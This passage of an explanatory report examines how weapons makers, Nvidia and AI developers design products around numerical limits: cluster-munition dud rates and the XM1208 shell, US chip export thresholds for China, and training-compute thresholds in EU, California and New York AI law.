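Burke also described two designs from an Army research centre, both intended to meet the one percent limit. They show that a limit on the failure rate encourages more reliable submunitions but not necessarily fewer of them. PRAXIS carried four submunitions, each as wide as the inside of the shell. DPICM XL carried 60 and resembled the older shells, whose submunitions the Army calls Dual-Purpose Improved Conventional Munitions. The Navy was working on a similar shell with a large number of submunitions.

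The limit treats all of these designs alike, although they would leave very different numbers of duds.

| Shell | Submunitions | Duds from 100 shells at a 1% rate | Duds from 100 shells at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| PRAXIS | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| XM1208 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| DPICM XL | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| M864 (older shell) | 72 | 72 | 720 |

(The older shells did not meet the limit. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) gives dud rates of 2 to 14 percent for this family, or about 140 to 1,000 duds from 100 M864s.)

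If DPICM XL had achieved a one percent dud rate in combat, it would have been a large improvement on the M864. But almost all of that improvement would have depended on the dud rate, because at 10 percent in the field, 100 of the new shells would have left 600 duds, well within the range for 100 of the old ones. Of the designs Burke describes, this one and the Navy's come closest to passing a test without ensuring the result it was meant to produce.

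Earlier attempts had lowered the dud rate but had not brought it below one percent either, according to Mark Cancian, a defence researcher quoted by Military Times. He said the difficulty was doing so at an acceptable cost and weight. In 2018 the Army chose two other shells, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Successfully Conducts First Cannon Delivered Area Effects Munition Test*. The XM1180 is for use against heavily armoured vehicles, and the XM1208 is for use against people and light vehicles.

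### Checking the XM1208 against the treaty

The XM1208 is the American name for Israel's M999. In 2017 Burke wrote that it was designed to meet the one percent limit, so the Army was already interested in the shell while the deadline set in 2008 still stood. On 30 September 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract to Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The Intercept puts the deal at $210 million over three years, while Basmaci and Chappell give a ceiling of $829.1 million. Both figures may be right, since the contract allows further orders. The Army is also looking for American factories that could make 30,000 shells a year.

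A 2025 Army brochure, quoted by Military Times, describes how the shell works. A time fuze releases nine M99 submunitions over the target area. They arm as they fall, each steadied by a ribbon, and a proximity fuze detonates each one about 1.5 metres above the ground. If that fuze fails, there are four back-ups: one triggered by impact, one pyrotechnic and two electronic. Each submunition contains about 1,200 pieces of tungsten, according to The Intercept, which cites an Army publication.

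| Treaty condition | XM1208 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Nine | Met |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No published weight, probably about 1.5 kg | Almost certainly not met |
| Each detects and engages a single target object | Explodes above the ground after a timed release | Not met |
| Electronic self-destruction | Two electronic back-up fuzes | Probably met |
| Electronic self-deactivation | The shell includes a thermal battery, but its role is not public | Not established |

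The weight is an estimate based on the SMArt and M85 shells, which each carry up to about 14 kg of submunitions. Nine submunitions with that total weight would be roughly 1.5 kg each. If each weighed more than 4 kg, a shell as heavy as SMArt would have less than 11 kg left for the steel body and everything else.

The weapon would fail the condition on targets even if it met the one on weight. Army Contracting Command's *PROJECTILE, 155 MILLIMETER*, the notice to potential manufacturers, describes a weapon for "imprecisely located enemies within an area". A proximity fuze measures the distance to whatever is below it, which may be a soldier, a parked car or bare ground, and does not choose one object to attack.

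The evidence on self-deactivation is harder to interpret. A thermal battery supplies power only for a short time, so it could serve as the deactivating feature. The notice lists the battery among the shell's parts but does not specify whether each submunition has one. Even if each does, the impact and pyrotechnic back-ups might work without power. The contractor owns the complete technical drawings, and the Army cannot release them.

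A weapon must meet all of the Convention's conditions to be excluded, so the XM1208 is a cluster munition under the Convention. Campaigners classify it that way too. The Cluster Munition Monitor for 2026 counts the contract as a resumption of Israeli cluster munition production, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Military Times suggests that the Army wants to carry multiple submunitions without violating treaties, but the Army's notice mentions only compliance with Pentagon policy. Having nine submunitions instead of ten doesn't help the shell meet either rule. A designer trying to satisfy the Convention would have had to start with the sensors, because the shell fails the condition on targets regardless of how many submunitions it carries. The Pentagon's failure-rate test doesn't limit the number of submunitions.

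The XM1208 probably reduces the danger from duds. Even if its submunitions failed as often as the M85's did at the Lebanese sites, about one in ten, each shell would leave 0.9 duds on average, compared with 1.4 for an M864 at the lowest failure rate in Military Times' range. The advantage would disappear if the Army fired more of the new shells to cover the same ground. One year's planned American production would contain 270,000 submunitions, which would leave 2,700 duds at the one percent limit and 27,000 at one in ten.

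The one percent rule does not limit the harm from the explosions themselves, which caused most of the casualties in 2025. The new shell's nine explosions would cover less ground than the old shell's 72 if each had the same reach, but the Army wants the new shell to be more lethal and to suit a wider range of targets. It has published no comparison of the areas the two shells endanger.

The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), a database of photographs of weapons, includes an image that analysts identified as the remains of an M999. The Guardian had published photographs of such remains in Lebanon. The photographs suggest that Israel has used the shell in combat, although the Cluster Munition Monitor still lists Israeli use as unconfirmed. They do not show how many submunitions failed. An Army spokesman told The Intercept that the XM1208 had passed all required testing, including for compliance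 with the Pentagon's policy, but gave no failure rate. If later evidence showed a failure rate above one percent, the Army could still buy the XM1208 under the features test, provided its submunitions have all four features.

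## Nvidia's chips for China and American export limits

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has repeatedly built versions for China that fit just under American export limits. The evidence that this was deliberate is stronger than for any of the weapons. The limits are public, and Nvidia has said that it designed chips to comply with them. It also sold the full-performance versions in China before the limits existed, which shows what it would have built without them.

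The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, introduced the limits in October 2022 to keep China from training AI models that could help it design weapons, plan military operations or carry out surveillance. A chip's performance is only a proxy for that danger, because the danger depends on what the owner does with thousands of chips working together.

### Lowering one number of two

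A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit on the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The performance limit was 4,800, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau calculated performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, gives the data transfer limit as 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on many chips at once, and a slow connection leaves the processors waiting for each other's results. Under the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials would review most licence applications for China with a presumption of refusal.

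Officials appear to have based both limits on an existing chip, Nvidia's A100. In August 2022 the government had sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia told investors that the letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 on both measures. The A100 scores 4,992 on processing performance and transfers exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

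A weapon must meet five conditions to be excluded from the cluster munition ban, but a chip could avoid the export limits by staying below the threshold on one measure. Nvidia lowered the transfer rate of its chips for China and did not change their processing performance.

| Chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate between chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 GB/s |
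| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s |
| H800, for China | 15,824 | 400 GB/s |

(The figures are for the versions Nvidia sells for large servers. The processing performance is calculated from the speeds on its datasheets.)

Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule. It told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limits. The H800 followed in early 2023. It was still legal to sell, even though it has more than three times the processing performance of the A100, the chip officials had based the limits on.

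Reuters reported estimates in May 2023 that the H800's slower connection would make some AI tasks take 10 to 30 percent longer than on the H100. But the H800 was still an improvement on what Chinese companies had. The internet company Tencent expected it to cut the training time for its largest model from 11 days to four.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has provided the best public account of what a Chinese developer achieved with these chips. According to its December 2024 technical report, the company trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s for about two months. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier experiments. In the company's tests, the model performed about as well as leading American models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

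DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow connections. One common way to train a large model is to split each layer across several chips, which then exchange data constantly. In a paper the following year, the engineers explained that they had avoided this method in training because of the chip's limited transfer rate. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or about 15 percent, to manage communication. The export limits were only partly responsible, because much of the traffic ran between servers over a separate network that Nvidia had not slowed. A developer with H100s would have faced some of the same problems.

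This is good evidence that the 2022 limits did not achieve their aim of making advanced models hard to train in China, since a Chinese company trained one on a fairly small number of chips that Nvidia had designed to comply. It is not evidence of military use, the government's underlying concern. The account also comes from DeepSeek itself, and some American officials doubt that it is complete. In June 2025 one told Reuters that DeepSeek had also obtained large numbers of restricted H100s, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

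By the time DeepSeek published its report, shipping the H800 to China without a licence had been illegal for more than a year, but the rule did not affect chips already there. A maker that finds a gap in an export limit can keep selling until the limit is revised, and the revision can stop only later sales.

### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the problem when it revised the rule in October 2023. It had learned that chips below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped the limit on transfer rate, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as the measure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. (One of the Bureau's replies to public comments still claims to keep that limit, but the text of the rule leaves it out.)

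The revised rule uses two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and addition in each step as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The area includes only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors.

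An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and addition as separate operations. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, TPP and performance density determine what an exporter to China has to do.

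| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice, to which officials may object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, to which officials may object |
| Any other combination | | None under these limits |

The Bureau added performance density "to prevent technical workarounds", in particular the purchase of many small chips in place of a few large ones. If TPP had been the only measure, a maker could have divided an H100 into four chips with a TPP of 3,956 each, all below the 4,800 limit. Their density would still be 19.4, so each would need a licence under the revised rule. The 4 kg minimum in the Convention on Cluster Munitions serves the same purpose. An H100 divided into ten chips with a TPP of 1,582 each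 would still escape the rule, because the density limits do not apply below a TPP of 1,600, though the buyer would have to house and connect ten times as many chips.

### Three chips under three limits

Within weeks, the research firm SemiAnalysis published specifications for three new Nvidia chips for China.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400, missed by 1.3% |
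| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2, missed by about 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600, missed by 3.5% |

Three products are too few for the bunching test, but each falls just within a different limit in the rule, which is very hard to attribute to chance. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, but much of it is disabled. The unused area helps it comply, because the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres would have raised the density to 3.2 or more and required advance notice. Japanese carmakers similarly benefited from extra weight that was of no use to drivers.

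Nvidia was open about designing products to fit the rule. In November 2023 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was developing compliant products for each category in the rule, including some that would need no advance notice. The rule also exempts chips that are not meant for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP of about 5,285, so the company released a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700. A spokesperson said this version was "designed to fully comply" with the controls after extensive discussions with the government.

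Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned chip companies at a defence conference that December that if they redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But about a week later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful. The H20 stayed on sale for another 16 months. Officials had chosen to leave some chips free of any requirement, so a company that built one was not necessarily defying them. The dispute was over whether the H20 was as limited as its TPP suggested.

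### Why the H20 was good at running models

The H20 was much weaker than the H800 for training, with 15 percent of its processing performance. If both chips ran equally efficiently, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same two months, instead of 2,048 H800s. The H20's faster connections might have reduced that number somewhat.

Running a finished model makes different demands on a chip than training one. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes per token.

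| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Time to read 70 GB | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic on one token | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Tokens per second for one user | About 48 | About 57 |

The arithmetic takes so little time that the H20's weak processors hardly matter, and its faster memory makes it about 19 percent quicker than the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would be more than 20 percent faster at running language models.

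The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. In this example, the H20 spends as much time on arithmetic as on reading when it serves about 37 users, and beyond that arithmetic limits its speed. The H100 reaches that point at almost 300 users. The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts, because a chip can work on all the tokens of a prompt together, which makes arithmetic speed the limit. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take the H20 almost five seconds and the H100 less than one.

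The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 more of it than the H100 has while cutting processing performance by 85 percent. This mattered more as developers began to get better results by having models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, because a model's capability then depends partly on inference compute, the operations it uses when it answers. Developers also train such models partly by having them generate many trial answers, and the H20 is better suited to this work than to ordinary training.

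### Whether the redesigns defeated the limits

The claim that Nvidia's redesigns defeated the limits is strongest for the A800 and H800. These chips kept all of the originals' processing performance, and Nvidia changed the specification that customers could most easily work around. The Bureau found them nearly as capable as the originals for training, and DeepSeek's results support that finding.

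The H20 better supports the opposite view, that complying with the limits reduced China's capability. To make up for the H20's lower performance, a Chinese company would need nearly seven times as many chips, with the electricity and buildings to match. Chinese developers have also complained of a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A year later, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading proprietary models, to less training compute. These statements are more persuasive than most because a company usually has little reason to advertise its model's weaknesses.

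Both views leave out the possibility that the controls may have pushed China to develop its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in May 2025 that they had, and called the controls "a failure". Huang has an interest in that conclusion because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but the Bureau had accepted in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap. The argument also applies more to a complete ban than to limits that let Nvidia keep selling some chips. On balance, the 2022 limits did little to restrict training, and the 2023 limits did a good deal more but still allowed sales of the H20, which can run models.

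### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, transfer rate or a combination of the two. As with the A100 in 2022, officials based the limit on a particular product, and they imposed it by letter without changing the published limits. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on H20 stock and orders.

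The administration reversed its decision about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, President Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue in return for licences. But by then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

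Nvidia was also preparing a reduced version of its newer Blackwell chips for China. Trump had suggested in August that he might allow one with 30 to 50 percent less performance, but in November the White House ruled out Blackwell sales for the time being. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 instead, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 15,824, more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's.

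Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision by saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a Bureau announcement. This aim differs from the one in 2022, and it makes the H200's high performance less of an objection.

### A limit on what a company may ask to sell

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials now consider applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. By AMD's datasheet, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit was set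 just above that of an existing chip.

The new rule also makes it much less useful to design a chip for China:

- By the Bureau's summary, the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. For a chip made only for China, half of American shipments is zero.
- The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
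- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

An H20 designed under this rule would fail the condition on American sales, even if its performance were far below the limits. The testing requirement also exposes chips to a 25 percent tariff, because they are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States before they go to China. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes the tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips and exempts those for use in American data centres.

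Meeting all these conditions only entitles a company to have its application considered. The outcome depends on officials, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people saying Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. It also depends on Beijing. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China. The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under China's own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

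Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, roughly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason.

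At the end of 2026, American policy therefore sorts chips by numerical limits but decides most of the important sales case by case. A company can still tell from the 2023 limits which weak chips generally need no licence, but the government can override those limits by letter, as it did with the H20. For stronger chips, the limits determine only whether a licence application has a chance of approval. As a result, chipmakers gain less from designing to a limit, but the outcome is harder to predict and more open to political bargaining.

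The government has also set a new limit for companies that rent out chips. Chinese companies can use American chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that many lawmakers regarded this as a loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Officials will consider these applications case by case too. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

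Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 758 H200s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. The rule restricts how much computing power Chinese customers can use at one time, but not how long they can use it. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, a customer using 750 H200s, just below the limit, could repeat the training of V3 in about five months.

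## Training-compute thresholds in European and American AI law

The European Union, California and New York have set thresholds for the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, whereas export limits restrict which chips a developer can buy. A model that passes one of these thresholds is still legal, but its developer has extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers, publishing information about it and reporting serious incidents.

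### How a model enters the stricter European category

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, for example to public health or security. *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

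High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training takes more than 10^25 operations in total.

A model's provider is the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name, even if the company is headquartered elsewhere. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model passes the threshold, or of the day the company learns that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so they should estimate the total compute before the run begins, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

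A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting during training and afterwards. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as development of the same model, so a company cannot restart the count by releasing an improved version under a new name. (The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.)

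### Exceptions on both sides of the threshold

A provider above the threshold may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as test scores or forecasts of them. The Commission will consider the argument that a model is less capable than the leading ones, but not that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because in its view the provider still has a risk to manage. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it agrees with the provider.

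The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the model's inputs and outputs, its test results and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one.

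A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the duties. It still benefits from staying below the threshold, because the Commission would have to justify including the model, rather than the developer having to justify its exclusion.

Designation applies only to general-purpose models. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. ESM3, the protein model that some researchers want the Commission to designate, took about 10^24 operations, but proteins are not on that list. The guidelines also exclude specialised models of weather or physical systems trained with the same amount of compute. They allow exceptions, but supporters of designation would have to show that ESM3 is versatile before its dangers became relevant.

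The Commission set the 10^23 figure to fit existing products. It calculated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters and got totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It revised its first proposed figure after a public consultation because it decided that small models built purely for research were not typical of what the Act should cover.

### Duties and enforcement in the EU

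Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model free of charge under an open-source licence don't have to do the first two. Above 10^25 operations they lose that exemption, and all providers take on four more duties:

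- to evaluate the model
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks. Any company that passes the threshold takes on new duties, but one that releases its models openly has slightly more to lose because it also loses an exemption.

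The duties have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for small developers, such as 15 percent for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

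The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. But only official technical standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

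### What counts towards the total

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The European total is "cumulative", and the guidelines generally require providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

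| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (data produced by an AI model), including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of models whose parameters the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns | No |
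| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Tests of the finished model | No |
| Experiments that contribute only what the staff learn from them | No |

The rules on merging and on parent models give very different results for similar work. A developer that starts from another model's parameters must count all the operations used to train that model, but a developer that trains a new model to imitate the other model's answers, a technique called distillation, does not count them.

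A provider may estimate the total from its hardware, using the formula given earlier for processors, running time and speed. It may also work from the design of the model. For a typical large language model, the guidelines use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

About two of the six operations process each token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Generating a token requires only the first two.

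Suppose a developer builds a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters. The developer also uses a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, and keeps only the best tenth.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating 10 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
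| Training on the best 1 trillion | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 billion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.01 × 10^25 |

The model is just above the threshold, but only because the developer has to count the synthetic tokens it discarded. Without them, the total would be 8.3 × 10^24. Read literally, the guidelines would also let the developer exclude all the compute used to generate the synthetic data by publishing it, bringing the total down to 8.1 × 10^24. The Commission might well object, because it exempts public synthetic data on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, and that reason doesn't apply to a company that generated the data itself.

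The guidelines accept an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8.3 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used almost 1.1 × 10^25. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold could correspond to a true total above it. The margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it makes the threshold less precise in practice.

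The European count is in one respect harder to reduce than the performance score in the American export limits. That score gives an operation on 8-bit numbers half the weight of one on 16-bit numbers, while the European guidelines count both equally. A developer that switches to shorter numbers may save time and electricity, but its European total stays the same.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

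Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the original is in the systemic-risk category, the modified model is too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

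The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more operations for a larger model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the systemic-risk category and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these levels.

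The one-third rule can leave a gap when two companies work on the same model. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the fine-tuning used only 31 percent as much compute as the original training, so under the guidelines the second company is not a provider, and the first company did not pass the threshold. If the first company had done both steps itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company was a provider, or designate the model.

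### The federal threshold from 2023 to 2025

The United States had a compute threshold before the EU did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, which ESM3 would have exceeded.

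Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that no known model had passed the US executive order's general threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, while about 20 appeared to have passed 10^25. They also point out that the order did not make clear whether compute used for fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the general threshold apparently never applied to a known model, and there was too little time to learn whether developers would have avoided it.

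California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether the law should depend on cost and the number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes milder duties but uses the same compute threshold.

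### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects.

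The original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models distilled from these if they had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million in computing, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. The amended definition contains neither cost test and doesn't mention distillation. A developer can therefore distil a large model into a small one that the law doesn't cover, whereas the original text would have covered the more expensive of these small models.

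New York replaced the cost tests with California's revenue test. Both laws call a company a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A large company therefore cannot escape the heavier duties by moving its model to a small subsidiary. Companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

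The table shows which duties depend on compute alone and which also depend on revenue. A dash means passing the threshold does not by itself create that duty.

| Duty | EU, above 10^25 | California, above 10^26 | New York, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious safety incidents | Compute | Compute | Compute |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | – | Compute | Compute |
| Make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | – | Compute | Compute |
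| Assess and reduce the most serious risks | Compute | Compute and revenue | Compute and revenue |
| Protect the model against theft | Compute | Compute and revenue | Compute and revenue |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | – | Compute and revenue | Compute and revenue |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | – | Compute and revenue | Compute and revenue |
| File an ownership statement and help pay for the regulator | – | – | Compute and revenue |

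The basic facts include the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, and both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In the safety framework, the developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or evades control. The framework must also state the developer's own thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, so the compute threshold serves as a first filter,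 as Heim and Koessler recommended.

The revenue test matters even more for penalties. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. A company with less revenue still has duties under the law, but the penalty clause does not apply to it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original penalties were ten times as high.

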